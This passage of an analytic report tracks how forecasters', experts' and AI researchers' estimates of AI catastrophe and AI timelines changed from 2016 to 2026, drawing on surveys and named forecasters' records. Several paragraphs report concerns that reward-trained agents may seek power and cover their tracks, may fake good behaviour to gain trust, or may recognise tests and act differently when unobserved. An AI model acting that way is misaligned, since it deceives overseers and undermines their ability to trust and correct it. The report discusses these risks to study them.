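Greater impact and greater risk are connected, though. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress. Anyone who agrees and comes to expect faster progress should raise their estimate of the risk.

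The same experts also associate rapid progress with large benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast that American life expectancy would reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. They expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid. That is more than double the recent rate, but far below the 15% that the worried participants in the 2023 debates considered a real possibility.

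### Why the superforecasters moved

FRI collects written reasons with each forecast, but its summary of the 2026 survey gives none for the superforecasters' larger rise. Its summaries can also leave out detail. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that FRI's post about an earlier LEAP survey made superforecasters sound more confident in AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because its business depends on human forecasters, but its complaint is a reason to be cautious about inferring forecasters' reasons from a few averages.

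Individual forecasters have given their own reasons. Todd, for example, had stopped doubting the faster trend by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts afterwards. Correcting a trend line in this way didn't require a new view about whether abstract arguments deserve trust.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville describes a different kind of change, in his view of how well AI can forecast. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and had suspected that the models might be poor at producing original insights. By August 2026, language models had solved important open problems in mathematics, and he dropped that objection and judged AI forecasters to be close to human performance. He works with an AI forecasting company, and his change of view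 concerned only one ability, but it is a clear example of a concrete result removing a general doubt about what language models can do.

Neither account explains what the panel's superforecasters were thinking. A second repeat of the Richter-scale question would help, but FRI's summary of its June and July 2026 survey doesn't include one, and no later repeat is known.

No known survey has asked the XPT's 169 participants for their estimates of AI risk again either, although their answers from 2022 would make a much better starting point. FRI's 2025 paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* only scored the old forecasts.

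## The same questions put to new samples: catastrophe forecasts and researcher surveys

There is no known second round of answers from the XPT's participants, so the next best way to see whether estimates of AI risk have changed is to put the same questions to other people. Statisticians call this a repeated cross-section. It works well when every sample comes from the same population, as in national opinion polls. This is harder to achieve with AI experts because each survey defines the group differently.

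### AI catastrophe, 2022 and 2026

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel about AI catastrophe, using the XPT's definition. Its summary gives medians for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. The XPT's AI experts had answered without assuming anything about progress.

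| AI catastrophe | XPT AI experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 12% | 2% | 10% |

A person's overall estimate must lie between their estimates for the safest and most dangerous cases. If every LEAP expert considers rapid progress the most dangerous case, the panel's overall median for 2100 can be at most 10%, and it is probably well below that because few experts would be certain of rapid progress. So LEAP's experts were less worried about this century than the XPT's AI experts had been, despite almost four years of fast progress in between. Their overall median for 2050 can be no higher than the XPT's. For 2030 it could be higher or lower, and the XPT's forecast for that date also covered about three and a half more years.

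Superforecasters would make a cleaner comparison, because they all qualify through their forecasting records and two samples of them should be fairly alike. Their current median for catastrophe by 2100 would be the most useful figure for testing the disposition hypothesis. But FRI's summary gives catastrophe medians only for the experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters now put the risk above or below the 2.13% of 2022.

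FRI does report superforecasters' forecasts for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance by the end of 2050, compared with 62% from the median expert and 35% from the public. The panel most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks. Superforecasters evidently think AI will probably do serious harm. But some airliner crashes kill more than 50 people, and a catastrophe in the XPT's sense would kill more than 800 million, so the 70% forecast is almost no guide to how likely they think the larger event is.

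### How recruitment could lower the experts' estimate

The fall among experts could have happened without anyone changing their mind. About 42% of the XPT's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, while FRI weights LEAP's answers so that people with ties to the movement count for about 14%. Suppose experts with such ties give an average risk of 20%, the others give 4%, and nobody revises their estimate. A panel in which 42% have ties would average 10.7%, and one in which 14% do would average 6.2%.

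The 20% and 4% are invented, and the 42% covers all of the XPT's experts, including those on nuclear war and disease. Still, the example shows that recruitment alone could produce a fall of roughly this size, even when everyone's estimate rises. If everyone in the example raised their estimate by a quarter, the second panel would average 7.8%, still well below the first panel's original figure.

Another difference is that the XPT's experts discussed their forecasts in teams, while LEAP's experts fill in a survey alone. Discussion changed few minds in the XPT, so this difference probably matters less than who took part.

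But some of the fall could be real. LEAP's optimists and pessimists both wrote that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules first. Good Judgment's superforecasters had raised a similar doubt about Carlsmith's argument, so this seems to be a lasting source of disagreement that better language models do little to resolve.

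Government action could help to resolve the question. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models had already been released. In 2023, some of the worried participants had lowered their estimates when governments began to take notice of AI, so experts may have done the same since. Repeated surveys of new samples can't distinguish such a change from a change in who answered.

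### Why faster progress adds so little risk

By 2026, LEAP's panellists expected AI to have more impact than they had a year earlier, and the rapid world must have looked likelier to many of them. A rough calculation shows how much that should have raised their estimates of catastrophe. Suppose that only the slow and rapid worlds are possible, and take the experts' medians for 2100:

risk = P(rapid) × 10% + P(slow) × 2%

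A forecaster who gives the rapid-progress world a 25% chance gets a risk of 4%. Doubling that chance to 50% raises the risk only to 6%. Even certainty would raise it only to 10%, half of what the median worried participant in 2023 gave for existential catastrophe, a narrower outcome.

The same point holds for likelihood ratios. To raise the probability of the rapid world from 25% to 50%, the forecaster needs evidence that is three times as likely in the rapid world as in the slow one. That is strong evidence about the speed of AI, but its likelihood ratio for catastrophe is only about 1.5, because only 10% of the rapid worlds end in catastrophe, and so do a few of the slow ones.

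The 25% is only an illustration, since LEAP's scenario question did not measure how likely panellists thought rapid progress was. The calculation also leaves out the moderate scenario, and a weighted average of the scenario medians may differ from the median of the experts' overall estimates. For example, three experts might give 0.1%, 2% and 9% for the slow scenario and, in the same order, 10%, 4% and 30% for the rapid one. Their medians are 2% and 10%, as in LEAP. If each expert gives both scenarios a 50% chance, their overall estimates are about 5%, 3% and 20%. The median of those estimates is 5%, while averaging the two scenario medians gives 6%.

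LEAP's forecasts for different dates suggest another reason why shorter timelines add so little to the risk estimate. In the rapid world, the median risk grows by about 0.2 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, and by about 0.1 points a year after that, so the experts seem to expect the most dangerous period fairly soon after powerful AI arrives. If AI arrives a decade earlier, that period also comes a decade earlier, but a question that runs to 2100 already included most of it. Shorter timelines should raise the estimate a lot only for people who had expected powerful AI after 2100, or who think that an early arrival leaves too little time to prepare.

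FRI also asked about catastrophes from any cause. In the rapid world, the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone, which leaves about 5% for everything else. FRI gives no such total for the slow world, but the median expert attributed roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk there to AI. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%, which again leaves about 5% for everything else. On these rough figures, the experts think rapid progress makes AI more dangerous but adds little to other risks. Some of them would reject this split between AI and other causes, because they expect AI to play a part in almost any catastrophe.

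### AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

A much larger series of surveys also found shorter timelines but little change in risk estimates. AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey invites people who have published at leading AI conferences, regardless of their views on risk. Most questions stay the same between surveys, and almost all of those asked in 2023 were identical to those of 2016 and 2022 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

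| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Researchers' forecast date for human-level AI hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts finished the 2022 survey before ChatGPT appeared and ran the next in October 2023, after GPT-4. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the researchers' 50% date for the automation of every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

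The new chatbots may not explain all of the 13-year shift, because AI Impacts also changed whom it invited. In 2022 it wrote to authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 people. AI Impacts reports in the *FAQ* on its methods that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level AI sooner than the rest and gave higher estimates of the risk. If the added venues brought in more of these researchers, part of the shift came from the change in the sample. Comparing only the NeurIPS and ICML authors from the two rounds would show whether it did. On existential risk, AI Impacts got similar answers after it widened the pool.

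*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the same 13-year shift and warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. That bias would make the forecast dates too early in every round, so it would not by itself explain the shift.

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. More than 1,000 researchers answered. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. This is odd because the previous year's median date for machines doing every task better than people was 2047. Such machines could presumably solve the problem too, so its date should be the earlier one. Researchers may have become more cautious between the surveys, but it seems more likely that they answer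 a question about one hard, specific task differently from a question about all tasks at once.

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in the month the survey results came out, about 28 years ahead of that median, so the researchers could have changed their minds a great deal after the survey. Todd gives no extinction median for 2024, so the median is known to have stayed flat only up to 2023.

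### How much the wording matters

The date of 2047 depends heavily on how AI Impacts words the question. Its survey asks about human-level AI in two ways: when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. In 2023 they were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, 69 years apart.

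The format of the question also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the number of years until machines had a 50% chance of doing every task, and their median answer was 20 years, or 2043. It gave the other half a list of dates and asked for a probability at each. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that this half gave a median of 30% for 20 years ahead and reached 50% only at 40 years, or 2063. The format should make no difference, but it moved the date by 20 years, more than the 13-year shift during the year in which GPT-4 was released.

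AI Impacts then turns thousands of answers into one date by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the probabilities for each year. The average reaches 50% in 2047. Adamczewski combines the questions about tasks and occupations, uses medians instead of averages, and gets 2073. Neither choice is obviously correct, and Adamczewski has very low confidence that medians are better.

The 13-year shift is still meaningful. AI Impacts kept both versions of the question and the same method of averaging, so most of the distortion should be about the same in each round. The shift is therefore stronger evidence that researchers' timelines for human-level AI shortened than the 2047 figure is of when they expect it.

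Adamczewski's analysis also shows how widely researchers disagree. Asked in effect about 2048, a quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For the automation of every occupation by 2080 or 2100, the answers form two large clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. So researchers within a single profession are divided much as FRI's two groups are. A median is a poor way to track this division because many people can move from one cluster to the other while the median barely changes, until the larger cluster loses its majority and the median jumps.

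### Why the extinction median stays at 5%

ESPAI asks about the worst outcomes in several ways. In 2023, every respondent divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction given as an example of an extremely bad effect. Respondents also answered one of three versions of a question about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. One version asked whether AI would cause this, another whether AI would cause it within 100 years, and the third whether people's inability to control AI would cause it.

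The median answer was 5% for every version except the last, which had a median of 10%. The last median should not be the higher one, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A few extra words doubled the median, which had not happened over seven years of AI progress.

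Shorter timelines give little reason for a higher answer to most of these questions, because only one version has a deadline, and it is a century away. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that human-level AI will arrive eventually, and thinks it would then have a 5% chance of causing extinction. Their answer is 4.5% whether they expect human-level AI in 2060 or 2047. That answer changes only if they think the earlier date makes AI more dangerous, or if the speed of progress has made them surer that AI will arrive at all.

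Rounding hides smaller changes. AI Impacts calculated how the median would change if the least worried people had dropped out or skipped the question about extinction or disempowerment. In the worst case, the true median would be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is 5%, the same as the recorded median, so many respondents evidently wrote exactly 5%. Someone whose real estimate rose from 4% to 6%, as in the two-scenario calculation, might well write 5% both times.

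Larger changes can also leave the median unchanged. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Where the share was 38%, another 11% of respondents could have doubled their answers from 5% to 10% without moving the median. Tracking the share who answered at least 10% across survey rounds would be a more sensitive measure. The flat median does rule out a very large shift, such as half of all researchers coming to believe that the risk is 20%.

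Critics of the survey worry instead that it attracts respondents who already fear AI. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many other sceptics also declined, the median would be too high.

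The survey probably didn't lose enough skeptics of AI risk to change its median estimate. About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. A tiny informal poll suggested that up to a tenth of nonrespondents might have stayed away because of their opinions, a share AI Impacts thinks is too high. If that share is right, all of those people would have answered close to zero, and the other nonrespondents resemble the respondents, then the median for everyone invited would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers. For extinction or disempowerment, that is still 5%.

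It is harder to answer the objection that the questions themselves bias the responses. If asking about extinction makes people take it more seriously, everyone will give too high an answer, even people who had no opinion beforehand. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before extinction came up. But one wording produced an answer of 5% and another 10%, which shows that the answers are easy to influence. A constant bias would at least affect all the rounds alike.

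AI Impacts also asked how much thought people had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" had the same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as everyone else. This is some evidence against the idea that scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, since people who had barely considered the subject should then have been less worried. However, thinking about social effects is not the same as knowing the safety literature, and 5% may simply be what people write to express a small chance, so respondents who gave the same figure may have meant quite different things.

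The researchers also don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more. Of the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. The sample surely includes argument-driven forecasters, base-rate reasoners and many people who are neither, in unknown proportions. The researchers' shorter timelines and flat risk estimates fit the idea that people's background theories decide how they interpret AI progress, but we can't tell from them whether the base-rate reasoners moved more than the others.

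### A majority for slowing down

Researchers' views on policy may have changed more than their probabilities. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems. This result concerns policy preferences, so it may not show a rise in concern, which ESPAI had not found by 2023.

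But support for a slowdown doesn't show how likely a researcher thinks a catastrophe is. LEAP's median forecast of catastrophic risk by 2100 is eight percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. A researcher who accepted those figures could favour a slowdown while putting the overall risk at 5%, and could have held that estimate since 2016. Another might put the risk at 20% and still oppose a slowdown, for fear that less careful developers would take the lead. People may also want to slow AI down to protect jobs or elections. The majority in Sandle's report therefore cannot serve as the next data point in the ESPAI series, which would have to come from a survey that repeated ESPAI's questions about extinction and sent them to authors from the same conferences.

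## Public records of named forecasters: who held steady and who moved

Surveys seldom show why estimates changed, but some forecasters have been publishing dated estimates since before ChatGPT and explaining their changes of mind. If the disposition hypothesis is right, the argument-driven forecasters among them should have kept their risk estimates roughly steady, because they already expected powerful AI.

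### Yudkowsky and Carlsmith

Eliezer Yudkowsky's conclusion has changed least. In June 2022 he published a long list of reasons why the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would probably kill everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) lists his estimate as over 90%. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky helped write, calls human extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he took the same position in a January 2026 debate.

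Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens if people build superintelligence, so news that they may build it sooner doesn't affect it. When an estimate is this close to certainty, a large change in the odds can also look small. In a New York Times profile that Currier (2025) excerpted, the reporter recalls Yudkowsky giving a 99.5% chance at their first meeting. Going from 90% to 99.5% multiplies the odds by 22, and the same multiplication would take a sceptic from 0.12% to 2.6%. But the meeting may have come before the 90% figure, so the two numbers don't show that he moved.

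Yudkowsky's forecasts about AI's abilities are easier to check. In early 2022, he and Paul Christiano, another early alignment researcher, argued about whether AI would advance smoothly or in jumps. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave less than 8%. AI's win in July 2025 favours Yudkowsky's view of AI progress by about two to one, but it surprised both men.

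According to the Guardian's review of his 2025 book, Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. One failed forecast about a different technology is weak evidence about AI, but it bears on how far to trust his long arguments, and base-rate reasoners mainly object to relying on such arguments.

In May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Joe Carlsmith raised his 2021 estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2070 from 5% to more than 10%. He explained in his essay on predictable updating that 5% was too low for how frightened he expected to be, which has little to do with new evidence. The superforecasters' low figures later shifted his view slightly downward. In September 2025, he still treated alignment as a high-stakes problem and set out how he thought technical work might solve it (Carlsmith 2025, *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*).

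### Christiano's estimates, 2019 to 2026

Christiano helped invent the standard method of training language models on human ratings, and he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. His record is the most informative because his moderate starting estimate left room to move either way. The 2019 figure comes from AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* and the 2021 figure from an interview by Filan (2021).

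| Date | What he estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Average share of the future's value lost because people fail to align AI | About 10% |
| December 2021 | The same | 10–20% |
| 2023 | AI takeover | 22% |
| 2023 | Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% |
| September 2026 | The same within three years | 15% |
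| November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | About 10% |

The first two rows are average losses, in which a 20% chance of losing half of the future's value would count as 10%, so they aren't directly comparable with the 22% for takeover. Christiano warned in 2023 that his numbers had about half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next, a difference of 1.4 in log odds with no new evidence. His record up to 2023 is consistent with no change.

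The 2026 figures differ because they cover such short periods. In 2021 he told Filan there was a 5–10% chance that AI would do most of what people do, much faster, within ten years, and a 50% chance within 40. If a quarter of the futures with such AI end in takeover, which is close to his 2023 figure, his risk for the ten years to 2031 would have been about 1–2.5%. By September 2026 he gave 15% for the next three years alone.

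Most of that rise could come from a change in when Christiano expects powerful AI. In 2023, he put the chance of AI takeover at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he again saw a 50% chance of disaster in 2026 if developers press ahead as fast as they can. The conditions aren't identical, but the match suggests that his view of what happens once AI becomes powerful has barely changed. Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI, thinks Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing.

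Evidence of danger played some part too. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gives two main reasons for his concern. The first is that AI may soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress enormously. The second is that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and cover their tracks. He writes that recent incidents show this is "not just a theoretical possibility." His later rise follows rules he had given AI Impacts in 2019, when he said that seeing AI behave well only to win trust and betray it later would change his mind, and that his 10% estimate would be higher if AI came soon.

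Between September and November 2026, Paul Christiano's estimate of the risk of AI takeover within a year rose from 4% to about 10%, a 2.7-fold increase in the odds. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematics results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, and to a finding by METR about Anthropic. In the interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he also gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. The factor of 2.7 is very rough because his exact words on risk were "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

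Forecasters' reasons for changing their estimates matter more than the factor by which the estimates changed. In FRI's 2023 study, the median sceptic thought that an AI solution to a famous mathematics problem would be no evidence about the risk either way. Christiano, an argument-driven forecaster, became more worried partly because of AI results in mathematics, which he took as evidence about when powerful AI would arrive.

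### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario in which AI surpasses people in 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered that the most likely single year, but their medians were later. The table gives Kokotajlo's and co-author Eli Lifland's medians for AGI at different times, taken from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

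| When they held the view | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, before ChatGPT | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Kokotajlo moved his median 41 years earlier before ChatGPT's release and only two years earlier in the months around it. The first two medians in this record are reconstructed from probabilities he gave for 2040, and the third was for a "point of no return" instead of AGI, but those details can't explain such a large difference between the shifts. His biggest change came in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, and he had made most of his revision before the XPT began.

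Lifland behaved more like a base-rate reasoner. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people in AI and AI safety were biased towards them, or had joined the field because they already held them. He then shortened his timelines in response to concrete results. In July 2022 he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks that also surprised the XPT's participants. By January 2024 his estimate had moved another 12 years earlier, probably because of faster progress such as GPT-4. He attributed a later change at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines.

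The gap between the two men's medians shrank from 31 years in 2021 to three years in April 2025, almost entirely because Lifland changed his. This matches the disposition hypothesis's prediction for timelines, but the sample is only two people, and they ended up working together.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then both moved their dates later. Kokotajlo was persuaded by an argument that large gaps remain between good benchmark scores and full automation, and he suspected that a slowdown in one kind of training had also influenced him. Lifland corrected errors in the group's model and took account of evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

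In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. He now thought the length of software task AI could complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also lowered the task length he thought AI would need to reach, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates and a new method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers.

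A much larger change followed in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that below 4%. All the authors now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI will become good enough in 2027 for a company to prefer an all-AI research staff to the best human researchers. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

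So people who expect fast AI progress can be surprised too, and an outcome they had thought so unlikely left them room to raise their estimates of risk. But the group's published updates are mostly about dates. Kokotajlo's best-known risk figure, a 70% chance that AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity, comes from a single newspaper interview in June 2024, so it doesn't show whether his estimate changed over time.

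Mowshowitz thinks many forecasters moved too late. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he asks what anyone had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, given what the companies were already reporting about their own pace. Lifland's record supports this view to some extent. From July 2022 to April 2025 he revised his median five times, always towards an earlier date. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would be 1 in 16, which is mild evidence that he reacted too little each time. His reversals since then look more like following the evidence.

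### Two surveys of the AI safety community

Forecasters with public records may not be typical of their community, so surveys of that community are a useful check. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, ran one such survey in 2021. In February 2026, the organisers of a private summit on existential risks surveyed its attendees.

| | Bensinger, 2021 | Summit, February 2026 |
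|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk | 59 leaders and thinkers working on existential risk and AI safety |
| Outcome | A future drastically less valuable than it could have been | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Cause | Too little technical safety research, or AI that doesn't do what its deployers intended | Any |
| Deadline | None | 2100 |
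| Median | 20% for the first cause, 30% for the second | 25% |
| Mean | 30% and 40% | 34% |

The medians are very similar, even though everything from ChatGPT to AI agents arrived between the two surveys. Both are about five times the 5% that AI researchers in general gave in the ESPAI surveys.

The surveys asked different questions, though. The 2026 survey's deadline of 2100 should lower its answers, while counting every cause should raise them. "Disempowerment" is also vague. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose power, which they thought might not be bad. Another counted a future as disempowerment only if few or no human values survived. The first survey's wording would have included many dystopias in which people remain in charge.

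The two surveys also sampled different people. One reader of the 2026 results complained that the organisers had selected heavily for people who share one set of views. Another, who had not seen the guest list, guessed that the organisers had done only a middling job of inviting the leading critics of those views. People who had become less worried since 2021 might have left the field and so missed the second survey. The median could have stayed steady because argument-driven forecasters held steady, or because newcomers who shared the community's concerns kept replacing members who lost interest.

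The 2026 survey is better evidence about how timelines relate to risk. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, with AGI defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. People with earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. People in this community who agree about when AGI will come can still disagree about the danger almost as much as members picked at random.

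There are signs that the community now worries about different kinds of risk. When asked where extra effort should go, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more on the danger that a small group of people uses AI to seize power. On average, respondents wanted slightly less effort on takeover by misaligned AI, mostly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. Some of them may have thought that misalignment already gets enough attention, or may have found the classical argument for AI risk less convincing than they once had.

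### Language models and the classical argument

Before language models, the case for AI risk relied heavily on the difficulty of telling a machine what people want. In one of Yudkowsky's examples from 2007, someone asks a wish-granting machine to get their mother out of a burning building, and it gets her out by blowing the building up. The argument was that human values have too many unstated parts for anyone to write them all down, and that a powerful system would exploit whatever was missing.

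Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, argued in late 2023 that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, and that older writing on AI risk had implied this would remain hard for AI. Earlier that year, in a discussion called *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, he had given a single-digit percentage chance that AI suddenly takes over and quickly kills everyone. His estimate for extinction or disempowerment from any cause was higher. Barnett knows the classical arguments well, so distrust of theory probably doesn't explain his scepticism.

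Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. Bensinger had published an essay in 2013 called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. A con artist can understand a victim's wishes without sharing them, and an AI system could likewise predict what people would approve of while pursuing something else. If so, a model that understands human values is about equally likely whether alignment is easy or hard (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

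The two sides disagree partly about what the old argument predicted, but timing matters too. If models understand human values before they become dangerous, developers can use that understanding now, for example by having one model judge another's behaviour. That would make alignment easier than it looked in 2010. But training against a judge rewards whatever the judge approves of, including behaviour that only looks good. Christiano described this worry in his September statement.

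*Personal Statement on AI Risk* is by an OpenAI researcher who had expected language models to become an ordinary, clearly harmless technology, as earlier kinds of AI had, and who still thinks they learn far less efficiently than people. The researcher is alarmed that models increasingly recognise when someone may be testing them, so good behaviour in a test is less and less informative about how they would behave unobserved. If so, the reassuring evidence from chatbots becomes weaker as the models improve.

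A forecaster can take all of this evidence seriously and still end up with the same estimate. Someone who starts at 20% might give the models' grasp of instructions a likelihood ratio of one half, and the faster progress and recent incidents a combined ratio of 2, which would bring them back to 20%. They would then give the same survey answer as if they had ignored everything since 2022.

### Sceptics who moved and sceptics who didn't

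The best-known changes of mind came from AI scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 and warned that AI was becoming dangerous. He no longer believed, as he once had, that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. The performance of large language models had persuaded him that digital systems might learn better than brains do.

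Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and saying in April 2024 that the existential threat was more than 50%. He explained at the time that the higher figure was his own view and that he usually gave a lower one out of respect for colleagues who disagreed. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Hinton told the BBC in 2026 that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Hinton had clearly moved by 2023, but his later figures show no trend.

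Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that human-level AI might be years or decades away. He had previously thought it could take decades or even centuries. He cited the unexpected abilities of systems such as ChatGPT. Much of his work since then has been on the risks of AI.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter changed even faster. In June 2022 he called GPT-3 clueless in The Economist, quoting some of its silly answers to silly questions. In an interview a year later, he described the collapse of his core beliefs about the mind as traumatic and said AI's progress frightened him.

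These three cases are good evidence that language models shocked well-informed people. They are weaker support for the disposition hypothesis, because each of the three forecasters had relied on a theory of how intelligence works or how hard it would be to build, not on the frequency of past disasters. The new systems contradicted those theories.

The economist Bryan Caplan is a much better example of a base-rate reasoner. He is known for betting against dramatic predictions and has won many of these bets. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams, he bet Barnett that no AI would get As on five out of six of them by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A about two months later, which all but settled the bet, and Caplan conceded that he had been wrong about AI's progress. The result had no effect on his 2017 bet with Yudkowsky about extinction, which Caplan wins if people are still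 living on Earth's surface at the start of 2030.

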